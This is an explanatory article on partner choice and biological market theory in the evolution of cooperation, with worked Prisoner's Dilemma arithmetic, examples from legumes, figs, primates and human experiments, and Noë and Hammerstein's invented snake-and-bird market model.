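# Partner Choice and Biological Markets as Explanations of Cooperation

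## The problem of cooperation between unrelated partners

Partner choice means deciding whom to interact with by comparing potential partners. Biologists, psychologists and economists use it to explain cooperation. In this explanation, individuals who can choose their partners pick those who treat partners well, leaving those who treat them badly without partners. Biological market theory, which the biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein (1994) set out in *Biological markets*, adds supply and demand, so what one side must offer depends on how many rivals offer the same thing. Researchers have applied these ideas to fish that clean other fish, plants that feed fungi on their roots, human generosity and, recently, people choosing between human and AI partners.

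Since the 1960s, evolutionary biologists have asked why an organism would help a non-relative at a loss to itself. Partner choice and biological markets both bear on this question.

### Why costly help is a puzzle

An individual's fitness is its expected contribution of offspring to the next generation. Heritable behaviour becomes more common if it raises fitness and dies out if it lowers it. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3. The pair gains 2 units in total, but a tendency to help spreads only if helpers themselves gain fitness overall.

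Much help does not pose this puzzle. Sachs, Mueller and colleagues (2004), in *The evolution of cooperation*, sort the explanations into three groups. In the first, help is a by-product of selfish action and has no extra cost to the helper. In the second, help goes to relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favors helping when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the act above is worth 1.5 to the helper's genes and costs 1. Cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so the same act is worth only 0.375. Between unrelated individuals it is worth zero, however large the benefit. The third group is directed reciprocation, in which help goes selectively to those who give something back. Partner choice belongs to this group.

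The standard model of the hard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to help (cooperate) or not (defect). With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, a player's payoffs are:

| | The partner cooperates | The partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **The player defects** | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. But if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each party gains by being selfish but all do better if all cooperate.

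Suppose a population plays this game, and each individual has 10 offspring plus its payoff, which can be negative, from one encounter with a random partner. If half the population are cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average and leaves 10.5 offspring. A defector earns 1.5 on average and leaves 11.5. In the next generation the cooperators' share is 10.5 out of 22, a little under 48%. Defectors average one more offspring than cooperators at every mixture of the two types, so the cooperators' share keeps falling until none remain. Each individual then has 10 offspring, compared with 12 in a population of cooperators.

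Defection is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can beat it once it is common. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 against their 0. Cooperation is not evolutionarily stable, because a lone defector among cooperators earns 3 against their 2. Stability depends on these individual payoffs, not on the good of the population. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that stable arrangements for exchange in general almost always leave some joint gain unrealised. People can often recover that gain through a contract that a court will enforce. Other organisms have no courts, so an exchange between them lasts only if continuing it serves each side's own fitness.

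Cooperation is hardest to explain between species, because shared family genes cannot account for the help. Darwin recognised, as Sachs and colleagues note, that natural selection could not favour a trait in one species solely for the benefit of another. Even in a mutualism, where members of two species interact and both benefit, one partner can gain by taking too much. Yucca moths, for example, pollinate yucca flowers and lay their eggs in them, and the larvae eat some of the seeds. The plant and the moth need each other, but a moth that lays more eggs than the rest can leave more offspring at the plant's expense.

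### Reciprocity between partners who cannot part

An individual that helps another can recover what it gave up if the two meet again. Trivers (1971), in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, built a model in which selection acts against cheats, individuals that accept help and return none. He applied it to cleaning partnerships, bird warning calls and human relations. Biologists now call this mechanism direct reciprocity, in which A helps B and B's later help to A depends on that earlier help.

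Hamilton had suggested to Trivers that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could model cooperation between unrelated partners. In 1981 Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the analysis that made the game famous among biologists. The analysis centers on tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

Let w be the probability that the pair plays another round. At w = 0.9 the pair plays ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 2 a round, 20 in all. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. So once tit-for-tat is common, steady defection loses by 20 to 3. At w = 0.2 the pair plays only 1.25 rounds on average, tit-for-tat earns 2.5, and the defector's 3 wins. The dividing line is w > c/b, with c the cost of helping and b the benefit.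 Here that is one third. (A player who always cooperates does exactly as well as tit-for-tat among tit-for-tat players, so the stability is not perfect. Such players can accumulate by chance, and defectors can then live off them.)

Direct reciprocity needs two individuals who meet repeatedly and can each help the other. People also help strangers they will never see again. Indirect reciprocity covers this case. A helps B, and a third party who knows that A is helpful then helps A. The arithmetic is much the same. Suppose that everyone helps unless they know the other to be a defector, and that they know this with probability q. A cooperator among such players earns 2 per pair of encounters, one as giver and one as receiver. A defector receives help only from those who do not know its record, and earns 3 × (1 − q). Cooperation holds when 2 > 3 × (1 − q), which again gives q > c/b, or one third.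 Reputation matters for partner choice too, but in the standard models of indirect reciprocity chance decides who meets whom. A player who knows the other's record can withhold help but cannot look for a better partner.

### What the models left out

The two players in a repeated game cannot leave each other, so a player's only remedy against a partner who defects is to defect in return. Most organisms can also leave. A fish with a careless cleaner can sometimes swim to another, and a bee can leave a poor flower for the next one. A party's outside option is what it can get by leaving or refusing its present partner, and Hammerstein and Noë describe the repeated-game tradition as having omitted outside options.

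Hammerstein and Noë also doubt that field studies offer much support for direct reciprocity. Biologists had proposed several examples: coalitions of male baboons, vampire bats that share blood meals, vervet monkeys that trade grooming for support, and hermaphrodite fish that take turns providing eggs. Later work cast doubt on the interpretation of each. Hammerstein and Noë take the scarcity of convincing examples, nearly half a century after Trivers, as a sign that the mechanism has limited significance. However, they are judging a rival to their own theory, and the disputed cases are weaker evidence against it than refuted ones would be. They grant that more promising examples had recently appeared, including ibises that take turns leading a flying formation.

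The freedom to leave a partner can undermine the cooperation that repeated interaction makes possible. If players know nothing about those they have not yet met, a defector can cheat a tit-for-tat player, leave before the retaliation and start again with another. When cheating a cooperator earns 3 points a round and mutual cooperation earns 2, the defector earns 30 points over ten rounds, while two tit-for-tat players who stay together earn 20 each. Lee Dugatkin and David Sloan Wilson analysed a roving strategy of this kind in 1991 and called it Rover. Movement favours cooperators only if it brings them together or at least keeps cheats from finding them.

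### How assortment makes cooperation pay

Assortment, the tendency of cooperators to interact with other cooperators, can make cooperation advantageous even in a game played only once, without memory or retaliation.

Return to the population that is half cooperators and half defectors, with the same payoffs. Let a fraction a of all encounters bring together two individuals of the same type, and let the remaining encounters be random. At a = 0.5, a cooperator has a cooperating partner 75% of the time: half its encounters are with its own type for certain, and half of the others are with cooperators by luck. It earns 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. A defector has a cooperating partner only 25% of the time and earns 0.75. The cooperators now leave more offspring. Other values of a give:

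| Assortment (a) | Cooperators' chance of a cooperating partner | Defectors' chance of a cooperating partner | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The cooperators' advantage is a × b − c, whatever their share of the population, so cooperation spreads when a > c/b. This is Hamilton's rule with assortment in place of relatedness. Family life is one common source of assortment, since relatives tend to resemble each other and live close together. The two reciprocity conditions have the same form. The chance of meeting again, or of knowing a partner's record, makes the benefits of cooperation go more often to those who cooperate.

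Assortment also explains how reciprocity could begin. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors earns −1 per encounter, while the defectors earn 0 with each other, so it disappears. A few tit-for-tat players can do better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of their encounters is with each other. At ten rounds an encounter, the 20 points each earns from those meetings outweigh the points lost to defectors.

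The calculation has two limits. First, assortment changes who meets whom but not the temptation to defect within an encounter. A cooperator who meets another cooperator would still earn 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. Second, the calculation takes a as given and does not explain where it comes from. Offspring that settle near their parents will raise a without any individual comparing partners. Partner choice can also raise it. If everyone prefers cooperators and can recognise them, cooperators pair with each other and defectors are left with defectors. But choosing takes time and information, and choosers can make mistakes, so the amount of assortment that choice produces has to be worked out case by case. Ilan Eshel and Luca Cavalli-Sforza treated the assortment of encounters as a route to cooperation in 1982, several years before biologists spoke of markets.

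### How choice entered the theory

Biologists who studied mating had thought in terms of choice all along. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) Darwin explained the ornaments of male birds by the preferences of females, and the study of mate choice grew from there. Hammerstein and Noë point out that a biologist who shut one peacock and one peahen in a pen would never learn why the male has such a long train, because the explanation depends on females comparing him with other males displaying nearby. Researchers even spoke of a "mating market", though mostly as a metaphor. Looking back, Hammerstein and Noë find it puzzling that the study of cooperation did not also start from choice. They guess that this was a historical accident, because the question of altruism dominated the field from the 1960s onwards.

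In 1991, James Bull and William Rice distinguished two ways that cooperation between partners can be maintained. In the first, the same two individuals stay together long enough for the helper to benefit from helping, as in the repeated game. In the second, an individual deals with several partners and rewards only the cooperative ones, which requires no long history with any of them. As an example of this selective reward, they proposed that a fig tree could abort fruits in which a pollinating wasp had used too many of the ovaries for her own young.

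Noë came to the subject by studying baboons. In 1990 he argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma was a poor guide to the alliances that males form, and two years later he described these males as shopping for profitable partners. He and Hammerstein developed this observation into a general theory. They wrote that in the models used at the time, an individual decides whether to cooperate from the behaviour of a single potential partner. In their own model, the individual compares offers from several potential partners, who compete by offering more of what the chooser wants. They applied the same formal model to mating, to cooperation within a species and to mutualism between species.

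## Partner choice and partner control

When a partner cheats, an individual can stay and change its own behaviour, or deal with someone else. The first response is partner control, which means reciprocating or punishing a current partner's behaviour so that cheating does not benefit the cheater. The second is partner choice, which depends on comparing potential partners.

An observer can easily confuse partner choice with partner control. Suppose monkey A begins to groom its companion B less. Under partner control, A does this because B has been grooming A less. Under partner choice, A may do it because a third monkey, C, has begun to groom A more, even though B's behavior has not changed. Observing only A and B will not always show which is happening.

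Bull and Rice drew the distinction in 1991 but called partner control "partner fidelity." Noë introduced the current name in 2006, which avoids confusion with "partner fidelity feedback," a different concept.

### Punishment, switching, feedback and sanctions

Punishment is one kind of partner control. The punisher accepts a loss to impose a larger one on a partner that cheated. Tit-for-tat is milder because the player only stops helping, which avoids the loss that helping involves. Punishment is worth the loss only if the partner then behaves better.

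Partner switching means leaving a partner that has defected and taking whoever comes next. The switcher compares the partner it knows with the average of those it does not know, rather than comparing specific candidates. For this reason, Wubs, Bshary and Lehmann (2016), in *Coevolution between positive reciprocity, punishment, and partner switching in repeated interactions*, describe switching as a primitive form of partner choice.

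In partner fidelity feedback, a cheater suffers because its partner weakens and has less to give. The partner need not detect or respond to anything. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* (Momeni et al., 2013) gives the example of mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies in cells, which pass from parent to offspring inside the host's cells. A mitochondrion that harms its host therefore harms the cell line its descendants depend on. Partner choice, by contrast, needs an active mechanism that responds to a signal and that a mutation or a drug could disable.

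| Mechanism | What happens after B cheats A | Does it depend on what others offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity (control) | A stops helping B | No |
| Punishment (control) | A pays a cost to harm B, and stays | No |
| Partner switching | A leaves B for whoever is available | Only on the average |
| Partner choice | A deals with a better candidate | Yes |
| Partner fidelity feedback | A weakens and has less to give B | No |

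Sanctions are missing from the table because biologists disagree about where they belong. In a sanction, a host cuts the resources it sends to a partner that has failed to deliver. Different biologists have classed this as punishment, as partner choice and as a by-product of fidelity feedback. (Words such as "cheat" and "sanction" imply no intention when biologists apply them to bacteria and plants.)

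### A player who leaves

When A leaves B for a better partner, A exercises partner choice, but B loses the benefits of A's help, just as it would have if A had stayed and defected. Hammerstein and Noë make this point to correct the impression that their biological market theory should replace partner control models. In their later view, partner choice extends those models by adding outside options.

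The extension matters because losing a partner does more harm when a replacement is harder to find. Suppose A and B each earn 2 points per round by cooperating, and A leaves. If B can find an equally good partner at once, it loses nothing. If B needs five rounds to find one, it loses 10 points. How well B behaves therefore depends on how many other partners are looking, which a model of an isolated pair cannot represent.

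The option to leave a partner also interferes with partner control. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) added this option to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Players could escape retaliation by leaving, as the Rover strategy does, but cooperators could also discipline defectors by leaving them. On balance, the option increased cooperation.

Because leaving has both aspects, authors classify it differently. Wubs and colleagues define a partner control mechanism as any response that makes a defector's future payoff lower than a cooperator's, so they count switching as control. *Helping in humans and other animals* goes further and lists partner choice itself, along with ostracism, as a partner control mechanism. This usage is consistent, but it applies one term to both staying with a partner and replacing it, which have different consequences once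 candidates compete.

### Legumes and figs

Legumes such as peas and soybeans house soil bacteria called rhizobia in root swellings called nodules. The bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds in return. The bacteria multiply well inside a nodule and return to the soil when it dies. A strain that takes the carbon but converts little nitrogen could therefore outcompete more productive strains.

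Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, tested how soybeans respond to bacteria that fix no nitrogen. They took a normally cooperative strain and replaced the air around it with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria no nitrogen to fix and so forced them to cheat. They did this to whole plants, half of a root system and individual nodules, and the bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half.

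The smaller scales matter most for interpreting the results. A whole plant that gets no nitrogen from its bacteria may have less to give them, which would be fidelity feedback. When bacteria fix nitrogen in only one half of a root system, the same plant feeds both, so its general health cannot explain a difference between the halves.

Hammerstein and Noë call sanctions a specific form of partner choice, in which a large individual eliminates unproductive trading partners. Plant scientists tend to use "partner choice" more narrowly. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* reserves it for the stage before nitrogen fixation starts, when a plant might admit some strains and refuse others, and uses "sanctions" for what comes afterwards.

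By the narrower definition, peas are poor at partner choice. In *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* (2017), Westhoek and colleagues made a mutant strain that differed from its parent only in being unable to fix nitrogen. Pea plants could not tell the two apart before nodules formed, so they could not keep the mutant out. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) explains why recognition is unreliable in general. A bacterium can acquire the signals that let it into the host by taking up DNA from a compatible strain, and a single mutation can turn a good partner into a cheater without changing its signals. Bacteria also divide in hours, while their hosts take months or years to reproduce, so cheaters will arise far more often among the bacteria.

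Bull and Rice's fig tree may abort a fruit, along with the young wasps inside it, if a wasp has laid too many eggs there. Reciprocity cannot explain the wasp's restraint, because the tree has no later chance to repay her. But the tree holds many fruits at once and feeds some while dropping others, so it selects among partners after they have done their work. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* describes such arrangements as ones in which the host provides resources first and evaluates its partners later. It cites work by Jandér and Herre in which fig hosts with stronger sanctions had fewer non-cooperating partners. That correlation would be expected if abortion deters cheating, but it doesn't explain why the trees first evolved to abort fruit.

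### Response to cheating, or by-product?

The origin of sanctions came into dispute in 2010, when Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues published *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*. They applied the economic theory of employment contracts to mutualism, treating the host as the employer and the symbiont (the organism living in or on it) as the employee. They contrasted the "host sanctions" hypothesis, in which mutualism lasts only because hosts have evolved costly punishment of cheaters, with partner fidelity feedback, in which the link between the host's fitness and the symbiont's is enough to sustain it.

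*Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism* (2010) presents a coevolutionary model in which host sanctions were unlikely to evolve from scratch. It also re-examines published data on legumes and yucca moths, two textbook cases of sanctions, and finds the data consistent with feedback between host and symbiont fitness, not with sanctions. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette, in *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010), that a plant would seem to treat a cheating symbiont like any other environmental setback, such as infertile soil.

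Hammerstein and Noë accept part of this account for the yucca, which also aborts over-exploited flowers. The first yucca to abort them would have gained nothing from its effect on the evolution of moths, since that benefit would come much later and go to every yucca. They think it more likely that yuccas already had a general mechanism for aborting damaged flowers and fruit, and that sanctioning the moths began as a side effect.

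Critics raised the problem of multiple symbionts, and some arithmetic shows why it is serious. Suppose a plant makes 100 units of sugar with a full supply of nitrogen and 50 with none, and gives a fifth of its sugar to its bacteria. Fixing all the nitrogen uses 4 units of the bacteria's share. A single strain that has the plant to itself nets 16 units by cooperating (20 minus 4) and 10 by cheating, so feedback alone is enough to favor cooperation. Now suppose ten strains share the plant equally. Each nets 1.6 units if all cooperate. If one cheats, the plant still makes 95 units, and the cheat nets 1.9 because it fixes no nitrogen. Cheating spreads because the plant and the other nine strains bear most of the loss.

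In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) agreed that many hosts have several symbionts, but replied that plants are modular and generally limit or withdraw investment in a particular shoot, flower or root when it is damaged or short of resources. If each strain lives in its own nodule, and each nodule receives sugar in proportion to the nitrogen it supplies, the cheat in the example gets nothing instead of 1.9 units, and cooperation again yields more than cheating.

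The critics also objected that Weyl and colleagues had misread the literature by equating sanctions with costly punishment that evolved to discipline symbionts. A plant that stops feeding a useless nodule may save resources immediately, even if the bacteria don't change their behavior. On this reading, the two sides agree about most of what the plant does but differ over whether natural selection shaped the response specifically to deal with cheating bacteria.

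Later evidence has not settled the question. In the 2025 study of *Medicago*, a small relative of alfalfa, the plant's response to non-fixing bacteria went beyond failing to feed them and included defence reactions and the repression of symbiotic functions. But plants must defend themselves against microbes anyway, so the response could be another general mechanism put to a new use. When a different group submitted *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation* to the journal *eLife* in 2017, the referees, including Ford Denison, a co-author of the soybean experiment, said the results seemed consistent with fidelity feedback.

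*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) presents a model of plants and the fungi on their roots in which fitness feedback alone produces stable mutualism. But the feedback in that model is between one plant and one fungus, which is the easy case in the arithmetic above.

### Levels of selection

Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, argued that the same event can be fidelity feedback at one level of organisation and partner choice at another. One of the paper's referees gave the example of a plant whose roots contain separate patches, each colonised by bacteria. Where the bacteria supply nitrogen, the plant cells in the patch multiply and automatically feed the bacteria. Where they do not, both the plant cells and the bacteria die. This is feedback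 within a patch but choice for the plant as a whole, because the plant has rewarded the cooperative bacteria more than the others.

Shou therefore asks researchers to name the "entity" they are discussing, a biological structure whose birth, growth or death is separable from that of similar structures. A tree, a fig, a cell and a mitochondrion all qualify. An entity exercises partner choice if it directs benefits to cooperating partners over cheating ones when both are in equivalent positions in space. To test for this, researchers can offer the entity both kinds of partner and measure where the benefits go. To detect feedback, they can compare the frequency of cooperators in a spatially structured environment, where both choice and feedback can work, with their frequency in a well-mixed one, where only choice can.

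The referees found the idea useful but had doubts about the definitions. In a draft, Shou had defined feedback as whatever promotes cooperation when choice is absent or incomplete. One referee objected that this would include mechanisms nobody has yet discovered. The other thought the scheme's main strength was separating the effects of demography from those of flexible behaviour, and listed direct reciprocity, punishment and kin recognition as forms of choice. Shou's "partner choice" is therefore much broader than the comparison of candidates and includes most of partner control.

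The proposal settles how to label the root patches. It does less to resolve the argument between Weyl and Kiers, because the plant as a whole could reward better bacteria even if the mechanism did not evolve for that purpose.

### How researchers undercounted reciprocity

The same distinction affects how biologists look for reciprocity among animals. For decades they looked for turn-by-turn contingency, testing whether an animal is more likely to help a companion that has just helped it, or retaliates after a refusal. They found few convincing examples, and many concluded that reciprocity was rare. Schino and Aureli (2016), in *Reciprocity in group-living animals*, argue that this test can detect only partner control. An animal that decides whom to help by comparing how much each companion has helped it over months need not return any particular favour promptly.

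Suppose a monkey receives 60 minutes of grooming a month from B and 20 from C, and grooms B for 45 minutes and C for 15. If the timing of the grooming it gives is unrelated to the timing of the grooming it receives, a turn-by-turn test detects no reciprocity, even though a correlation across pairs shows that the monkey gives the most grooming to the partner that grooms it most.

Correlations of this second kind are common. Three meta-analyses covering dozens of primate species found them for grooming, for food and for support in fights. Researchers have reported similar patterns in ravens, rooks, jackdaws, coatis, spotted hyenas and vampire bats. Schino and Aureli regard such a correlation as the sum of control and choice, so they looked for studies that had measured both:

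- Japanese macaques and wild capuchin monkeys showed strong correlations across pairs and no short-term exchange.
- In a fasting experiment with vampire bats, the blood one bat gave another did not depend on what it had received from that bat in the previous trial. Across pairs, blood given and blood received were strongly correlated.
- In studies that estimated the time window for immediate return from the data, primates did return grooming more often than their baseline, but for only 7–35% of episodes. Removing those episodes left the correlations significant.
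- In a food-sharing experiment, capuchins tested in threes showed a stronger effect of choice than of control (effect sizes of 0.289 and 0.194). Control was weaker in threes than in pairs, which suggests that having alternatives reduces it.

They conclude that partner choice prevailed whenever researchers had studied both processes at once. In their explanation, partner choice requires only that an animal become more attached to a partner with each benefit it receives, so the animal doesn't need to keep track of favors. Partner control would require either some planning or an immediate return, and an immediate return is impossible when the partner wants help in a fight that has not happened yet.

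The weak step is to count whatever does not happen quickly as choice, on the assumption that any effect of control fades steadily with time. An animal could adjust its help to B according to B's help over the past month and ignore everyone else. This would be control with a long memory, and it would produce the same correlation. Simulated animals that interact with whoever is nearby produce it too, although Schino and Aureli report that this strategy lost to selfish rivals in an evolutionary test. The capuchin experiment is better evidence than the correlations because it varied whether an alternative partner was present, but it is small support for so general a claim, and its effect sizes come from unpublished data. Schino and Aureli ask for more experiments of this type and note that almost all their evidence comes from observing primates.

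*A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2025) repeats their complaint about the older work, arguing that tit-for-tat led field researchers to a narrow and extreme idea of reciprocity that left out partner choice.

### When each mechanism wins

Wubs and colleagues used simulations to test which strategies should evolve when animals can reciprocate, punish or leave. Individuals meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which helping lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. After each move, either player can end the partnership, which lowers both payoffs by 1. A player who stays can punish its partner, giving up 1 to reduce the partner's payoff by 2, and the partner can ignore this, leave or change its behaviour. There are 92 possible strategies, and individuals produce offspring in proportion to their total payoff.

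With a single round, cooperation stayed below 1%. With about six or more rounds, both partners cooperated more than 90% of the time. The mechanism that did best changed with the length of the game:

| Conditions | Most successful mechanism |
|---|---|
| Random meetings, 4–6 rounds | Reciprocity |
| Random meetings, 7–9 rounds | Punishment |
| Random meetings, about 10 rounds or more | Switching |
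| Random meetings, leaving costs 5 | Switching, but only from about 70 rounds |
| 30 rounds, in groups of fewer than about 300 | Punishment |

The payoffs explain why switching does better in long games. A reciprocator that meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and earns nothing afterwards. A switcher loses 1, loses another 1 by leaving, and then earns 1 a round if its next partner cooperates. It draws level with the reciprocator after the second round and is ahead from the third. If it meets several defectors in a row, it takes longer to catch up, and in a short game it may never do so.

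Partner switching loses this advantage in small groups, because if every other pair has stayed together, the only unpaired individual is the defector the switcher has just left. Punishment beat switching in groups of up to 28, even when individuals lost nothing by leaving. Wubs and colleagues therefore warn against assuming partner switching in stable primate groups without evidence.

The apparent conflict with Schino and Aureli, who expect group life to favour choice because it makes sampling and switching easy, arises because the two arguments concern different behaviour. In the simulation, an individual has one partner at a time and draws the next at random. A monkey has several grooming partners at once, and can move ten minutes of grooming from one to another without breaking any bond.

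The success of punishment in the simulations also depends heavily on the assumption that punishment changes a defector's behaviour for life. When the effect lasted only five rounds, punishment did best only in groups of up to about 52, reciprocity did best in groups between that size and about 76, and switching did best in larger groups. Wubs and colleagues acknowledge that biologists have found few examples of punishment between evenly matched animals, and suggest that the simulations set the punisher's losses too low.

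### Experiments with people

Barclay and Raihani (2016), in *Partner choice versus punishment in human Prisoner's Dilemmas*, tested whether people prefer partner choice or punishment. Volunteers played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which all could punish their partners but only some could leave them. Barclay and Raihani expected more punishment from those who could not leave.

In Barclay and Raihani's experiment, players cooperated more when they could leave their partners. Among players who could not leave, punishing a defector was more popular than withdrawing cooperation, while among those who could, punishing and switching partners were equally popular. Contrary to the prediction, punishment was more common when players could leave. Barclay and Raihani suggest that cooperators may have punished defectors and then left them, which would make punishment safer because the defectors could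 not retaliate.

Punishment did not make defectors cooperate more afterwards. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, had found much the same in a game between strong and weak players. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and adding punishment brought no further benefit. Both results count against the idea that people punish mainly to reform a partner, at least in short games between strangers. They also conflict with the assumption that made punishment succeed in the simulations.

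Arai and colleagues, in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022), asked whether people adjust to how easily others can leave. They studied 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan, where people have fewer opportunities to form new relationships. In both countries, those who thought others could easily find new partners reciprocated more and punished less. This fits the theory, because a partner who can easily leave is worth keeping happy and hard to discipline. But the finding is a correlation with participants' beliefs about everyday life. Participants noticed the experiment's cue about switching partners, but the cue did not predict their behavior.

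Martin and Cushman (2015) found that decisions to reward or punish a partner were more sensitive to the outcomes the partner caused, while decisions about whether to keep the partner depended almost entirely on the partner's intentions. This makes sense if the two decisions serve different purposes. Punishing a careless partner for an accident may still teach them to take more care, but someone deciding whether to stay needs to predict what the partner will do next, and an accident is a weaker guide to that than a deliberate act.

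## How a biological market sets the terms of exchange

Biological market theory explains the terms of an exchange by competition among potential partners. A partner that has not cheated can still be replaced if a rival offers more.

### Traders, commodities and the two restrictions

In a biological market, organisms exchange goods or services, and at least one side can choose among trading partners. These goods and services, called commodities, include nectar, shelter, grooming and protection from predators. Traders that offer the same commodity form a trader class, which can include several species. Ants guard aphids, caterpillars and plants in return for sugar, so all three belong to one class and compete for the same guards. Individuals can also change class. Noë (2016), in *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?*, gives the example of baboons, which let others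 into a food patch when they are dominant and groom others to gain access when they are subordinate.

Members of the scarcer class can always find a partner, so they can be selective, while members of the other class have to compete. A class can be in surplus even when the two sides have equal numbers. If males can mate many times in a season and females only once, males offer more matings than females can accept. Candidates compete without force by outbidding, which means offering more than their rivals. The sampling cost is what a chooser spends or risks to find and compare candidates, including time, energy and exposure to predators.

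Noë and Hammerstein limited their model in *Biological markets* to cases where candidates cannot drive rivals away by force and nobody can take a commodity without its owner's consent. Otherwise, the strongest candidate would win a partner whatever it offered, and traders who could take what they wanted would have no reason to offer anything in return.

Hammerstein and Noë later explained that they excluded force to keep the models manageable, not because they thought it rare. Male primates, for instance, obtain matings both by grooming females and by force. Hammerstein and Noë would like later models to include theft and parasitism among the strategies available to traders.

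### One snake and one bird

Noë and Hammerstein invented two species to show why the number of potential partners matters. A female snake, the "boa constructor", builds a nest mound in an open desert and guards it against every predator, but some of her eggs die in the heat. A female "shadowbird" can lay her own eggs in the same nest and shade it with her fan-shaped tail. The bird's eggs cannot survive without the snake's protection.

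A short tail shades the bird and her own eggs, while a long one also shades the snake's clutch. The bird grows her tail before she approaches a snake and cannot change it until the breeding season ends. The snake has 2 surviving eggs without a bird, 4 with a short-tailed bird and 6 with a long-tailed one. A bird with a place in the nest has 6 eggs, minus the equivalent of 1 egg for growing a short tail or 3 for a long one. A bird without a place has no eggs, and the same amount is still subtracted for her tail.

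| | The snake accepts the bird | The snake refuses the bird |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tail** | Snake 4, bird 5 | Snake 2, bird −1 |
| **Long tail** | Snake 6, bird 3 | Snake 2, bird −3 |

The snake decides last. She does better by accepting the bird whatever its tail length, because 4 and 6 are both more than the 2 she gets by refusing. Since the bird will be accepted either way, and gets 5 with a short tail but only 3 with a long one, she grows a short tail. The snake would do better if she could commit herself to refusing short-tailed birds, but she would lose 2 eggs by refusing one, so natural selection would not favour snakes that did it.

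### One snake and two birds

Now suppose two birds apply for the same nest. Each grows her tail without knowing how long the other's will be. The snake accepts the bird with the longer tail, or picks at random if the tails are equally long.

If both tails are short, each bird has an even chance of a place worth 6 eggs, or 3 eggs on average. Subtracting 1 for the short tail leaves 2. If both tails are long, each bird still averages 3 eggs, but subtracting 3 for the long tail leaves 0. If the tails differ, the long-tailed bird always gets the place, for a payoff of 6 − 3 = 3, and the short-tailed bird gets 0 − 1 = −1.

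| | The other bird has a short tail | The other bird has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Short tail** | 2 | −1 |
| **Long tail** | 3 | 0 |

The four payoffs are the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Growing a short tail is the cooperative move, but it benefits the rival. A long tail gives a bird 1 more whatever the other bird does. Both birds therefore grow long tails and have an expected payoff of 0, although each would have an expected payoff of 2 if both kept their tails short. The snake gets 6 eggs instead of 4.

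Here two rivals are tempted to defect against each other, and because they fail to cooperate, the snake gets a better partner. She only has to prefer the longer tail, and does not need to punish anyone or remember anything.

The long tail would only be a disadvantage to a bird that had no snake to attract. Such traits evolve through what Hammerstein and Noë call market selection, which is selection through partner choice outside mating. It acts on these traits as female choice acts on a peacock's train.

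Competition gains the snake 2 eggs and loses each bird 2, but these numbers cannot be added to find whether the three animals are better off in total. As Noë points out, fitness is success relative to other members of the same species, so biologists cannot convert a snake's gain into a bird's loss. Biological markets almost always lack a common currency.

### What the place has to be worth

Competition between the birds produces long tails only if a place in the nest is valuable enough. A long tail raises a bird's chance of getting the place from one half to certainty against a short-tailed rival, and from zero to one half against a long-tailed one. Either way, the bird gains half the value of the place on average, so growing a long tail is worthwhile if the place is worth more than twice the extra cost. In the example, the place is worth 6 and the extra cost is 2, so this condition is met.

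If a place is instead worth only 3 eggs, two short-tailed birds each expect 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A bird that grows a long tail is sure of the place but gets 3 − 3 = 0. So both keep their tails short, and the snake gets 4 eggs even though she has a choice of partners.

The "twice" in this condition comes from the number of birds. If four birds compete for the nest worth 6 eggs and all have long tails, each has an expected payoff of 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. A bird that grows a short tail instead loses only 1, so a population with only long tails is no longer stable. The stable outcome is for each bird to grow a long tail with a probability of about 74%. The snake then has at least one long-tailed applicant more than 99% of the time, while each bird's expected payoff is about −0.97, barely better than the −1 it would get with a short tail and no chance of a place. Two competing birds are enough for the snake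 to get a long-tailed one, and adding more doesn't benefit her further but leaves the birds worse off.

### Many choosers and many candidates

Most natural markets have many traders on both sides, and a candidate that one chooser rejects can try another. *Does Market Theory Apply to Biology?* (Bowles and Hammerstein, 2003) compares the snakes to employers. When few people apply, an employer has to take almost anyone who meets the minimum, but with many applicants it can choose.

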